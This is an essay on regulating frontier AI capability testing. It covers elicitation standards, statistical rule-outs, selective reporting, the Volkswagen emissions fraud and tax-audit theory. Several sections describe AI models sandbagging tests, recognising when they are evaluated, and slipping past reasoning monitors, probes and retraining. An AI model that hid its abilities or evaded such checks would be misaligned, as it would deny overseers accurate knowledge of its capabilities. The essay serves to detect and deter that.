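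Fine-tuning is harder to classify, since enough of it teaches a model things it couldn't do before. METR (2024) treats a failure as superficial if a small amount of training would fix it and the fix would carry over to other tasks, though it describes its guidelines as informed guesses. The distinction matters less when misusers can fine-tune the model themselves, because they will then have the ability whether the training revealed it or taught it.

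### What a testing standard should require

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's Code of Practice that covers the most advanced models, comes closest to an official standard. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes industry practice and is not binding, and METR's guidelines are advice to testers.

| | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | METR |
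|---|---|---|---|
| How much effort? | State-of-the-art methods, and at least what relevant misusers could manage | What relevant adversaries could realistically achieve | Basic fine-tuning and the best available tools, then work on the remaining failures |
| Which version? | The most advanced versions and those with the fewest safeguards | One the same as or very similar to the deployed version, and one that rarely refuses | Whichever available version performs best |
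| How long? | At least 20 business days for most risks and methods | A few days to a couple of weeks for models near a threshold, or longer if early findings call for it | Until the testers have fixed all superficial failures and dealt with at least the five main causes of failure |
| When to retest? | After significant changes to the model, its tools or testing methods; every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | When the results reach an expiry date or methods have improved | Later, by having another team try to beat the score |

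Developers' own policies are less specific. By METR's count, seven of the twelve published frameworks addressed elicitation as of December 2025. OpenAI's was among the more demanding, committing the company to use the highest-capability settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses. Google DeepMind promised only to "seek to equip" its models with appropriate scaffolding, aiming to resemble the systems that people would probably build with them. Those systems may be far less capable than what a determined attacker would build.

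The 20 days in the Code are a useful minimum because testers often run out of time. In 2024, METR had about ten days with early versions of OpenAI's o1 models and could not confidently put an upper limit on the models' capabilities. Small improvements to the scaffold had raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

Matching test effort to that of a realistic misuser is sensible, but it lets the developer decide who the misuser is. A company that imagines an impatient amateur can justify a much weaker test than one that imagines a patient, well-funded group. The regulator should therefore approve the description of the misuser, including skills, budget and time, before testing starts.

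A test can also be misleading if testers match the attacker's budget across the whole test rather than on each task. Suppose an attacker has $100,000 to spend on computing. A developer that spends $100,000 on a test with 50 tasks has spent only $2,000 on each, whereas the attacker could put the whole sum into one attack. Spending $100,000 on every task would cost $5 million. A cheaper compromise is to run all 50 tasks on a small budget and a random sample of five on $100,000 each. In a related approach, Microsoft's framework has testers extrapolate from the resources they used to those an attacker would have.

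"State of the art" is also difficult to enforce. The Code defines it as the forefront of research, beyond best practice, and two competent experts could disagree about where that is. A regulator could add a simple minimum based on the developer's own conduct. Developers have a strong incentive to get high scores for launch announcements, so if a company uses a special scaffold and a large budget to get one, its threshold tests should use at least as much effort.

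Developers often test a model while they are still training it, so they may not be **testing the deployed version**. The Forum says some are exploring whether they can test an earlier snapshot and use automated measurements to check that later changes were small. It warns that these techniques aren't yet reliable, so developers should assume the final version may be more capable.

The version without refusals may also be weaker than the model customers get, either because the developer made it from an older snapshot or because the extra training damaged other skills. Testers can check this by giving both versions the same harmless tasks, such as ordinary biology or programming questions. If the version without refusals does worse, its score on the dangerous tasks is probably too low.

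Developers also need to elicit capabilities properly on lightweight screening tests, because they can use the results to skip more demanding ones. Under the Code, a model can qualify as "similarly safe" partly by scoring no higher on lightweight benchmarks than a model the developer has already assessed. The developer can then skip outside evaluators and some reporting, though the Code requires a wide safety margin for this comparison. Under G42's framework, the company similarly presumes that a model is below a threshold if it does worse on relevant public benchmarks than another company's model that is definitely below it.

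**Retesting** has to happen when methods for eliciting a model's capabilities improve, as well as when the model changes. Google DeepMind's framework calls for a new assessment when a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. An unchanged model can also become more dangerous if someone publishes a better scaffold for it. An older version of Anthropic's policy addressed this by requiring that even existing models be reassessed once six months' worth of fine-tuning and elicitation methods had accumulated.

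Under the Code, a developer has to update its report if it gives a model new tools or more run-time compute. If the change is deliberate, the developer must finish the assessment before releasing the change. A material improvement in evaluation methods can also trigger an update, but the developer decides whether an improvement is material. A fixed expiry date for each rule-out would therefore be easier to enforce.

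### Who has to prove what

To rule out that a model reaches a capability threshold, a developer should have to present evidence that it doesn't. Reporting "no evidence that the model reaches the threshold" sounds similar but isn't enough, because a developer can always make that statement truthfully by testing badly.

Developers have used both standards. Anthropic's older policy required researchers to show that they could not get sufficiently useful results from a model, even with enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety once a model reaches a threshold. It doesn't specify in advance which evaluations will show whether a model has reached one, because the company thinks it is too early to do so. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what good risk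 assessment is. An enforcer would have the same difficulty deciding whether an argument was strong enough.

Suppose a dangerous-capability test has 50 tasks, the threshold is a 40% success rate, and the model solves 12 tasks, or 24%. The 50 tasks are only a sample of the tasks a misuser might care about, so the model's true success rate could be higher than 24%. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate, calculated with the Wilson method, a standard one, is about 14% to 37%. The upper limit is below 40%, so the developer can rule out that the model has reached the threshold.

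That margin is easily lost. The upper limit is just under 40% with 13 tasks solved and about 42% with 14. A slightly better prompt that brought two more successes would remove the rule-out, although the score would still be only 28%.

The same method requires at least 27 successes out of 50 to show that the model *had* crossed the threshold, because the lower limit must be above 40%. Results in between are inconclusive.

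| Tasks solved | What the test shows | If the developer must rule the threshold out | If a critic must prove a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–13 | The model is below 40% | No safeguards | No safeguards |
| 14–26 | Inconclusive | Safeguards | No safeguards |
| 27–50 | The model is above 40% | Safeguards | Safeguards |

A model that solved 26 tasks, or 52%, would not trigger the safeguards if critics had to prove that it had crossed the threshold. Smaller tests would make this problem worse, because with ten tasks, only a score of zero rules out a crossing and only a score of eight or more proves one. Developers that get the benefit of the doubt therefore gain by running small, uninformative tests. If they had to prove that a model was below the threshold, they would need larger and better tests.

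The rule does burden some harmless models. A model with a true success rate of 30% has about a one in three chance of passing the 50-task test. With 200 tasks, the chance rises to about 84%. So the developer can reduce this burden by testing on more tasks, which the regulator also wants.

Adding more tasks doesn't correct for weak elicitation. The confidence interval reflects only sampling error, so a model that refused half the questions, or used a broken tool, would get a narrow interval around a score that understates its ability. The Code requires a safety margin that accounts for under-elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments. A developer could estimate this margin from its previous models. If better elicitation methods raised the last model's score by 6 points in the six months after its tests, the developer should add at least 6 points to the upper limit of the new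 model's interval.

In the 50-task example, the allowance raises the upper limit to 43%, so the rule-out fails. If the model had solved 48 of 200 tasks, also 24%, the upper limit would be about 30% before the allowance and 36% after it. Adding the allowance to the upper limit is crude, and the next model may gain more than the last one did, but doing so is better than assuming that elicitation will never improve.

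Some companies already add safeguards when they cannot rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, as OpenAI did for Astra's cyber capabilities in August 2026. Anthropic determined in February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but cautioned about how confidently it could rule this out. A legal standard should specify whether a developer must rule out that a model has crossed a threshold or only determine that it has not. It could let a developer treat a model as below a threshold only if the upper limit of the model's estimated ability, after an allowance for better elicitation, is below that threshold.

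### Which failures count

A tester needs to know why the model in the example failed 38 tasks. METR's guidelines divide failures into groups and treat each group differently.

A spurious failure has little to do with the model's ability. The software may have cut off the instructions, or the model may have refused the task or submitted its answer without checking it, despite having plenty of budget left. The tester should fix the fault and run the task again, patch the run and continue from there, or count the run as a success. A real failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, has no obvious remedy. Testers should try to overcome real failures on practice tasks, but any that remain in the actual test count as failures.

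Some failures reflect trade-offs, as when a model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget. Telling it to hurry may help on that task but cause mistakes on another. METR lets testers either treat these failures as spurious or try to reduce them during practice and then accept those that remain.

Testers have to keep practice tasks separate from test tasks, because adjusting a scaffold to the test would overstate what the model can do elsewhere. The guidelines also recommend first trying the whole procedure on a well-known older model. If that model does much worse than expected, something is wrong with the test.

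These rules can change a result. If three of the 38 failures came from a software bug and the tester counts them as successes, the model is credited with 15 solved tasks, its upper limit is about 44%, and the tester can no longer rule out the capability. Counting all three as successes is probably too harsh, since the model would have failed some of them anyway. But the developer can avoid the penalty by fixing the bug and running the tasks again.

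At the end of testing, METR would have the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Another team should later try to find one. The declaration is useful even if nobody can check it immediately, because it replaces a vague impression of thoroughness with a specific claim that could prove false. For example, an engineer who had just seen a new scaffold add 10 points in a product team's experiments could not honestly sign it.

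### Whether testing can show that an ability is absent

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, while ruling out a capability requires an upper bound. However many methods a tester has tried, someone may come up with a better one.

This is true, and it defeats any claim that nobody will *ever* get a model to do something dangerous. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains how a more limited claim can still hold. The developer has a red team, a group of testers, play the attackers it is worried about. If the red team is at least as capable as those attackers and fails, the real attackers will probably fail too. The claim then depends on whether these particular attackers would find a better method before the testers did, not on whether one exists.

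Redwood Research gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber such terrorists, and each contractor is likely to be more skilled. The terrorists can copy scaffolds and jailbreaks that enthusiasts publish online, but the red team can copy them too.

The argument depends on the situation staying the same. A red team in June can't use a method published in September, and no red team can stand in for the whole machine-learning research community. Redwood Research proposes treating a changing situation as a series of short, stable periods and rerunning the tests for each. The rule-out then holds only until the next test. If that is six months away, an attacker may have several months with a method that the testers never tried, which is another reason for a safety margin.

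Retesting also helps only if the developer can still act on a bad result. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards or withdraw it. Once it has published the weights, or a thief has copied them, it can't take them back. A finding that a model with public weights lacks a capability has to hold for as long as people keep the files, against every method they invent. Testers should fine-tune such a model and leave a much larger margin, and for some capabilities no affordable test will be enough.

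The comparison is weaker for other attackers too. A national weapons programme may have more specialists than any red team a company could hire. The red team also usually works on safe stand-ins for the dangerous task, so its failure is reassuring only if the stand-ins are about as hard as the real task, or easier. The Forum adds that an attacker might combine two models, using one for ideas and the other for practical details, while developers usually test their model alone.

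All of this assumes that the model performs as well as it can when the red team tests it. Redwood Research treats deliberate underperformance by the model as a separate problem because hiring more people doesn't solve it.

### Records that let an outsider check the effort

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers disclosed about elicitation with the Code's requirements. Some details are useful, such as flexible limits on the amount of text a model could process in cyber tests, and results from weapons tests that allowed five attempts. But a list of methods doesn't show how hard developers tried when using them, or which results they left out.

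There is good evidence that developers report results selectively when it suits them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. It found that a few companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 such versions before it released Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of these findings. The study still shows that developers will choose among results if the rules let them, and they have a reason to choose the lowest when crossing a threshold would burden them. It isn't evidence that anyone has hidden *high* scores on dangerous capabilities, because the companies in the study wanted to look stronger.

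The effect can be large. Suppose a model has exactly a 40% chance of solving each of the 50 tasks. A single run of the test will yield about 20 successes. If the developer runs the test 27 times and reports only the worst result, it can expect to report about 13, which is just low enough for a rule-out. (Real runs will vary less if the model always solves some tasks and never solves others.)

The developer should therefore record **every run**, including those it discarded, and give a reason for each exclusion. The Code requires "all results" that are relevant to understanding the risk, but a developer could argue that an abandoned run isn't relevant. Under METR's guidelines, exclusions and repeats shouldn't lower the total score, and a significant drop is evidence of gaming. Faults in a test mostly cause failures, so excluding or repeating the affected tasks should usually raise the score.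 Suppose a model solves 15 of 50 tasks and the developer then drops five as faulty, four of which the model had solved. The score falls from 30% to 24% (11 of 45), and the threshold is ruled out again. The developer may have an innocent explanation, such as a task with a leaked answer, but it should have to give it.

**A test plan fixed in advance** limits such choices. It should list the tasks, the model version, the budget, the scoring method and the cutoff, and the developer should deposit it with the regulator before testing starts. The Forum agrees that this helps to prevent people from fishing for a particular result, but warns that a fixed plan is sometimes undesirable because testers often discover a flaw in an experiment only while running it. Developers should still have a plan, but testers could correct a flaw if they recorded when and why they did so, and reported the result under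 both the old and the new plan where the old one still made sense.

Developers can easily record testing budgets and staff time, and they would struggle to justify spending too little of either. The Code requires developers to describe the access and resources they gave their testers. A regulator should ask for figures, such as the compute used on each task and the hours spent improving the scaffold. If two engineers spent three days on elicitation for a biological threshold, but thirty engineers spent two months on elicitation for a coding product, the biological test wasn't state of the art by the company's own standards.

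The most informative record is probably **score against budget**. Both of these invented models solve 12 of the 50 tasks on the largest budget.

| Budget per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 14% | 6% |
| $10 | 20% | 12% |
| $100 | 22% | 18% |
| $1,000 | 24% | 24% |

Model A has nearly levelled off, and another tenfold increase in budget would probably add little. Model B gains 6 points each time the budget grows tenfold. If the trend continues, it will reach 30% at $10,000 per task, and the developer will no longer be able to rule out the 40% threshold. Running the whole test at that level would cost up to $500,000, a small fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. A standard could require developers to keep raising the budget until the score levels off or the budget matches that of the misuser in the threat model.

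An outsider also needs to read some of the transcripts, the full records of what the model did in each run. Under the Code, developers must give the AI Office at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are too few to catch many problems. If one run in ten contains a bug or a refusal that lowered the score, there is a 59% chance that none of the five samples has one. With 30 samples, the chance falls to about 4%. The AI Office can ask for more, and should whenever a score is close to a threshold. Transcripts from biological or cyber tests may be dangerous, so inspectors might have to read them on the developer's premises.

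Even complete records can mislead, because a score can level off before the model reaches its limit. A poor scaffold may lose track of long tasks and waste the extra budget, or the model may stop trying.

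## Checking whether a low score is real

A model may fail a test because its developer arranged the failure or because the model holds back on its own, and the examiner sees the same low score either way. If the model holds back on its own, the score misleads the developer too, so the developer has a reason to open its records and let the examiner study the model's internal workings. But if the developer arranged the failure, the examiner can't trust anything the developer supplies, including the copy of the model.

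An examiner who suspects a developer of faking a low score needs evidence that the developer couldn't prepare, such as results on tests it hasn't seen or from the version that customers use. If the model itself may be underperforming on purpose, the examiner can read its written reasoning, inspect its internal activity or train it briefly on the task, all of which normally require the developer's cooperation. Brief training can also reveal that a developer has trained a model to fail, provided the examiner gets the real model.

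### The Volkswagen case

Volkswagen's cheating on US emissions tests is the best-documented case of a company gaming a regulatory test. Under the Clean Air Act, a carmaker certifies to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that its cars meet the emission limits, and it can't sell a car without the agency's certificate. The Act also bans defeat devices, which are parts with a principal effect of bypassing or disabling a car's emission controls (OpenJurist, *42 USC 7522*).

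In 2006, Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine to meet stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides. They realised that they couldn't meet the limits and still attract enough buyers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. So they wrote software that recognised the official test, in which a car follows a published sequence of speeds on rollers. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, citing the EPA's violation notice, reports that the software used signals including the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The car ran its full emission controls during a test but reduced them on the road, where it emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the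 United States, from model years 2009 to 2016.

Researchers had measured high diesel emissions on European roads, and the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, expected cars built for America's stricter limits to do better. In 2013 it paid West Virginia University $70,000 to check. The team planned to drive along the East Coast but couldn't find diesel cars to rent there, according to WVU Magazine's *Double Exposure* (2016). In California it got three cars, two of them Volkswagens, from two rental agencies and a private owner, and fitted them with portable measuring equipment. It also tested the Volkswagens in the laboratory of the state regulator, the California Air Resources Board. The figures come from the ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*

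| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road, compared with the US limit | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit | Below the limit (0.022 g/km) |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit | Below the limit (0.016 g/km) |
| BMW X5 | At or below the limit, except on hilly rural roads (about 10 times) | Not tested |

The BMW met the limit in ordinary traffic, so neither the equipment nor diesel technology in general explained the Volkswagens' results. But it went far over the limit on hilly roads, so a demanding route can make even a mostly compliant car fail. The two Volkswagens exceeded the limit on every type of route, yet the same cars passed in the laboratory. Something about the cars had to explain that gap, though the measurements weren't enough to tell whether it was a fault or a fraud.

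The team reported its results in spring 2014. The two regulators then tested the cars themselves and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. For more than 18 months, employees blamed innocent technical problems. In 2014, engineers also refined the software to recognise tests more reliably, and the company installed the new version in customers' cars, presenting it as an improvement. Volkswagen engineers confessed to the California regulator on 3 September 2015, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the university's researchers. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* records that the agency added screening for defeat devices to its routine checks within weeks of the confession.

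In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and to pay $2.8 billion in criminal and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. Two earlier settlements over the cars and the environmental harm, worth $14.7 billion and $1 billion, brought the total in the United States to about $20 billion. The company also had to accept an independent monitor for at least three years and test its cars on the road with the type of equipment that had exposed it. Prosecutors charged six executives and employees.

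Regulators could have found the software much earlier. In the late 1990s, US agencies discovered that six makers of truck engines used software that made the engines run differently in the laboratory than on the road. The companies called it a misunderstanding, but after a $1 billion settlement they had to study emissions on the road, and West Virginia University helped them develop the portable equipment. Yet in 2013, regulators still tested diesel cars only in the laboratory, using a procedure that every carmaker knew in advance.

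After the scandal, the European Union kept its laboratory test but also began requiring on-road tests, for new car models in September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. At first a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road. That allowed for hills, weather and measurement error, but a car like the Jetta would still have failed.

### An auditing game for AI models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment, led by the UK's AI Security Institute, which showed that hidden ability in an AI model is hard to find. One group prepared five models for investigators to examine. Two did worse on certain tests than they could, and the group could restore their full performance, so it knew exactly what ability was hidden. The other three performed at their full ability, but the group gave two of them odd habits, such as switching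 languages, to confuse the investigators.

A separate team of three or four investigators then had to estimate the probability that each model was sandbagging. To win, the team had to give both sandbaggers at least 90% and each honest model no more than 50%, with readable evidence. It had 160 hours of staff time for the first round and 80 hours for the second, and could train the models only in the second.

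| Model | What it really was | Investigators' estimate, first round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on one set of hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with odd phrasing | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model made to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The investigators classified one model correctly in the first round and two in the second, so they would have done better on average by tossing a coin. After the first round they recommended deploying only Cedar. (They probably exaggerated their confidence, because the rules rewarded it.)

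**Reading the models' answers** failed because Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a genuinely weaker model. It also produced false alarms. An automated reader flagged Baobab partly because its score of 49.9% looked deliberately moderate. Yew was a copy of the investigators' small, trusted comparison model, padded with layers that did nothing. The investigators found its ordinary failures suspicious because they expected more from such a large model.

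**Changing the prompt** didn't separate the groups either. The investigators tried many prompts, including Bible verses. Some prompts unrelated to the task raised honest models' scores as much as useful ones did. Different honest models also responded to different prompts, so the trusted model was a poor guide to what was normal.

**Probes**, simple classifiers that detect patterns in a model's internal activity, did better. The investigators trained theirs to tell honest statements from dishonest ones, and the probes correctly flagged Cedar. But they also reacted to harmless double negatives in Baobab and Oak and missed Oak's sandbagging. The investigators couldn't be sure what the probes were measuring, so they largely ignored the correct warning about Cedar.

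Brief training on the task worked best. The investigators trained a model on a single correct solution from a stronger model and then retested it, which exposed Cedar's sandbagging. They ran out of time to try this on Oak with the hacking tasks, where later training raised its score by about 35 percentage points. Training on other tasks also exposed Cedar but not Oak, which sandbagged more selectively. Training the models to stop refusing requests exposed neither and lowered most scores.

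However, the same training raised some honest models' scores by 10 points. It brought most models close to 100% on noughts and crosses, because the opponent always made the same moves and a model could copy the winning game. The size of the gain also doesn't show how much ability a model was hiding, since Oak gained about 35 points when its true shortfall was 13.

Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that, for now, developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging instead of relying on methods to detect it. They want further research on probes as a second line of defence, and on open-ended tasks that have no example answer to train on. The advice suits capability thresholds because a regulator can base the rule-out on the higher score without knowing why it rose. The regulator needs to know the cause only if it wants to accuse the developer or decide whether the model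 is trustworthy.

The game had one team of investigators and ten models, including five from an easier practice round. In that round, the team caught one of the two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused no honest model. People had also built the sandbagging into the models, as a dishonest developer might. A model that began sandbagging on its own might leave clues in its reasoning that Cedar didn't, but it might also resist training better, for example by performing well whenever it detected signs of training and holding back at other times.

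### Detection results from 2026

Work published since then has produced some useful tools but no reliable detector. One idea comes from psychologists who check whether patients are faking memory loss. Someone who doesn't know the answers to 100 questions with four options each will get about 25 right by guessing, and has only about a 1% chance of getting 15 or fewer. A patient who does that badly probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this test on small language models told to do badly. The models favoured certain positions in the list of options instead of avoiding the right answers.

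A model that fails a test on purpose may favour certain answer letters. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that one small model, Llama-3-8B, chose option E or F in 58% of its answers when told to fail. An examiner can shuffle the options and see whether the model's choices follow the letters or the content. This takes little effort, but a more capable model could imitate both the score and the spread of answers of a model that doesn't know the material. A model can also prefer certain letters when it isn't failing on purpose.

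Probes still have the weaknesses they had in the auditing game. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) summarises research in which probes' performance varied between models and transferred poorly between kinds of deception. Training has proved more reliable. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) presents new ways to unlock hidden ability from inside a model, but notes that anyone with the access these methods require can already unlock it by fine-tuning.

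*Propensities Please* (2026) tests for sandbagging with harmless questions that the model has already answered correctly, so the researchers know it can answer them. They tell the model that the questions measure a dangerous capability, reinforce the claim by training it on invented documents, and then ask the questions again. If the model now gets them wrong, it is willing to sandbag. The models in this experiment also had instructions that gave them a motive to fail, so it demonstrates the method but isn't evidence that ordinary models sandbag. Passing this check would not show that a particular low score is real, but failing it would be a good reason to distrust all of the model's low scores.

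### METR's checks on GPT-5

When METR evaluated GPT-5 for OpenAI in 2025, one of the two less technical checks it used was to read the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. OpenAI reported in the model's system card that an automated monitor found no clear evidence of sandbagging in 789 runs. People then read some of the runs and saw the model reason about being tested, and in one case identify the exact task. Reasoning about being tested is common in recent models, and METR (2026) observed a substantial amount of it in GPT-5.6 Sol.

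A clean result is more reassuring when the monitor has a higher catch rate and checks more runs. In November 2025, METR checked 51 runs of a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, using a monitor that had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. The monitor flagged seven runs, all of them false alarms. If a model openly planned to fail in one run out of 50, a monitor with that catch rate would have about a 44% chance of finding nothing in 51 runs, but almost no chance of finding nothing in 789. More runs don't help if the model never writes its plan down.

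The second check was an **assurance checklist**, a set of written questions about things only the developer knows. OpenAI answered that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities or directly trained the model to hide its reasoning. It also said that METR's results matched what it expected from the amount of compute, and that it knew of no evidence contradicting them and no technique or internal tool that would drastically improve performance. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR also asked about the model's opportunities for sabotage, and OpenAI said it wasn't relying on the model for critical safety or testing work.

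In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR says the developer's answers made it more confident that the results weren't misleading. The answers are most useful when a model holds back on its own, because the developer knows what its training rewarded. But METR didn't verify the answers for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and a developer that had arranged the low score could lie. Having to declare to US customs that each imported car met the emission rules didn't stop Volkswagen from cheating, but its false declarations were part of the criminal case. An AI regulator should have a named executive sign the answers, make false ones punishable, and ask for the training records behind the most important ones.

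### A procedure for an examiner

An examiner should first recheck the scoring, because a large gap can come from the test itself. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of software task the model completes half the time, measured by how many hours the task takes a skilled human. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts to cheat as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider either figure a robust measurement. In the evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

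If the score is still low, the examiner can go through these checks.

| Check | Suspicious result | Innocent causes |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the tested model with the deployed one | The deployed model does clearly better on the same questions | A later version, a repaired bug, different settings or tools |
| Compare related tests | The score is far below what harmless tests of similar skills predict | Removed training data, refusals, an unusually hard test |
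| Compare earlier models | The dangerous capability falls while other abilities improve | A smaller model, side effects of new training, changed test software |
| Compare training checkpoints | The score drops suddenly before the official test | Training to refuse, a faulty checkpoint, chance |
| Run unseen tests | The model does better on new tasks than on known ones of equal difficulty | Easier new tasks, a fault in the old test |
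| Retrain briefly on the task | The score rises much more than in comparison models | Learning the answer format, copying the example, weak elicitation |
| Compare with real use | Users regularly succeed at things the model failed to do in the test | Easier tasks, more human help, failures that nobody reports |

**Confirming the model's identity** comes first, because the other checks are useless if they are run on the wrong copy. The developer can record a fingerprint of the model's weights when it runs the tests, and an inspector can compute it again on the servers that customers use. A match shows that the weights are the same, but the settings may still differ, and the model may still recognise tests and behave differently during them, as Volkswagen's cars did. The examiner should therefore also buy access through an ordinary account, as the university rented its cars, and send the same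 harmless questions to both versions.

The model or settings tested often differ from those released, usually for innocent reasons. OpenAI ran GPT-5's threshold tests at a higher verbosity setting than its customers could choose, and verbosity can change scores. In November 2025, METR received two versions of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max within four days. OpenAI told METR that the second was final, then said a day later that a bug might have affected the results.

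**Comparisons between scores** work best if the examiner predicts the result before looking at it. Suppose three earlier models scored 50%, 60% and 70% on general biology and 20%, 28% and 36% on a dangerous-capability test. A new model that scores 80% on general biology should get about 44% on the dangerous-capability test. If it gets 24%, the developer needs to explain the gap. It may have removed hazardous papers from the training data, in which case it should have records of which papers it removed and when.

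Sometimes the gap appears between two models of the same generation. On OpenAI's simulated networks, the small version of GPT-5 did better than the full version. An examiner might suspect that the full version was holding back, but OpenAI's explanation was that it typically didn't work for as long. An examiner could check this by making it work for longer and seeing whether the gap closes.

Checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training, can show when an ability declined. If successive checkpoints score 31%, 36% and 40% and the final model scores 24%, the examiner should look at what happened between the last checkpoint and the final model. The most likely innocent cause is that the developer trained the model to refuse requests. If so, a version of the final model that doesn't refuse should score about 40%.

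**Unseen tests** would have defeated Volkswagen's software, which relied on knowing the official test. An examiner can write 100 tasks, give the developer a random 50 in advance and keep the rest secret. If the model solves 12 of the known tasks and 24 of the secret ones, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The direction of the gap is also unusual, because a model normally does better on tasks its developer has seen. However, a model that recognises *any* test could do equally badly on both halves.

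**Brief retraining** needs a comparison group, because it also improves models that weren't underperforming. The examiner should give several trusted models the same training as the new model, then test them all on questions left out of that training. If the trusted models gain between 2 and 10 points and the new model gains 35, the new model was probably underperforming, though perhaps only because of poor elicitation. Retraining may produce a more dangerous model, so the developer should do it under its strictest security and delete the retrained model afterward.

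The examiner can compare a low score with the model's performance in **real use**. The developer can count how often customers complete tasks similar to those in the test, such as security firms looking for flaws in their own software, and give the examiner the totals without sharing private conversations. Incidents such as the July attack on Hugging Face are also evidence. METR has found that AI agents usually do worse in messy real situations than on benchmarks, so a model that does better in real use deserves attention. These comparisons work poorly for biological weapons, because few customers do anything similar and nobody should try the real task.

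A single warning sign is not enough to accuse a developer. Suppose 20 of 1,000 low scores are false, and a check catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of the honest ones. It will flag 18 false scores and 98 honest ones, so most of the scores it flags will be honest. The examiner should use a flag to choose the next test. Each innocent explanation can be checked. A low score caused by a software bug should rise once the bug is fixed, and a gap caused by different settings should disappear when both versions use the same ones.

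The developer should have a deadline for explaining a gap, perhaps 30 days, and should apply the safeguards for the higher capability level in the meantime. Volkswagen had no such deadline, and its employees stalled regulators with false explanations for a year and a half.

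## Choosing what to audit

Retesting a model or reading hundreds of transcripts takes skilled people days or weeks, so an enforcer can't check everything a developer reports. Tax agencies have had this problem for much longer. Taxpayers know their own income, but the agency doesn't. It can audit only a small share of returns, and it chooses which ones mainly by looking at the returns themselves. Anyone who plans to cheat can therefore fill in the return in a way that avoids attention. A developer that reports a rule-out can write its report to avoid an audit in much the same way.

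### What tax theory says

Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo set out the standard model of tax evasion in 1972. A taxpayer decides how much income to declare, knowing that the chance of an audit, p, is the same whatever the return contains. Each undeclared dollar saves tax at the rate t if no audit follows. If the agency does audit, the taxpayer pays a higher penalty rate, θ, on that dollar instead. Declaring everything is the best choice only if

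p × θ ≥ t

With a tax rate of 30% and a penalty rate of 60%, the agency would have to audit half of all returns to stop taxpayers from hiding income. Cautious taxpayers hide less than reckless ones, but even they hide some income whenever the probability of an audit times the penalty rate (p × θ) is below the tax rate (t), because hiding a few dollars puts very little of their income at risk.

Tax agencies audit far fewer than half of all returns, yet most people in rich countries pay most of what they owe. The model doesn't include an agency's ability to choose audits based on what each return reports.

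In *Income tax compliance in a principal-agent framework* (1985), Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde compared random audits with a cut-off rule, under which the agency audits every return that reports less than a certain income and none that reports more. Suppose the cut-off is $50,000. Someone who earns $40,000 gains nothing by claiming to earn $20,000, because the agency will audit either return. Under random audits, the same person would have a fair chance of escaping an audit, and the agency would spend some of its budget on people who had reported high incomes. Reinganum and Wilde showed that cut-off rules do at least as well as random ones and sometimes better. If taxes and fines are lump sums, cut-off rules are also the cheapest way to make people report truthfully.

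In practice, income tax rises with income, so people who earn more than the audit cut-off can still gain by under-reporting. If the cut-off is $50,000 and the tax rate is 30%, someone who earns $80,000 can report exactly $50,000 and save $9,000 with no risk of an audit. This gives people a reason to bunch at the cut-off, as they do at other thresholds.

The rule is also hard to sustain politically. If it works, everybody who reports less than $50,000 is telling the truth, so the audits find no evasion and look like a waste of money. If the agency cuts back its audits for that reason, evasion will soon become common. Paying auditors according to the evasion they uncover doesn't help, because they will then want to audit people who report $50,000 or more. An AI regulator whose checks keep finding no violations can expect its legislature to question why it needs the staff.

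A developer's report that its model has not crossed a threshold, called a rule-out, is like a taxpayer's report of a low income because it saves the developer money. A regulator has little reason to check a report that a model has crossed a threshold, since the developer takes on extra duties by making it.

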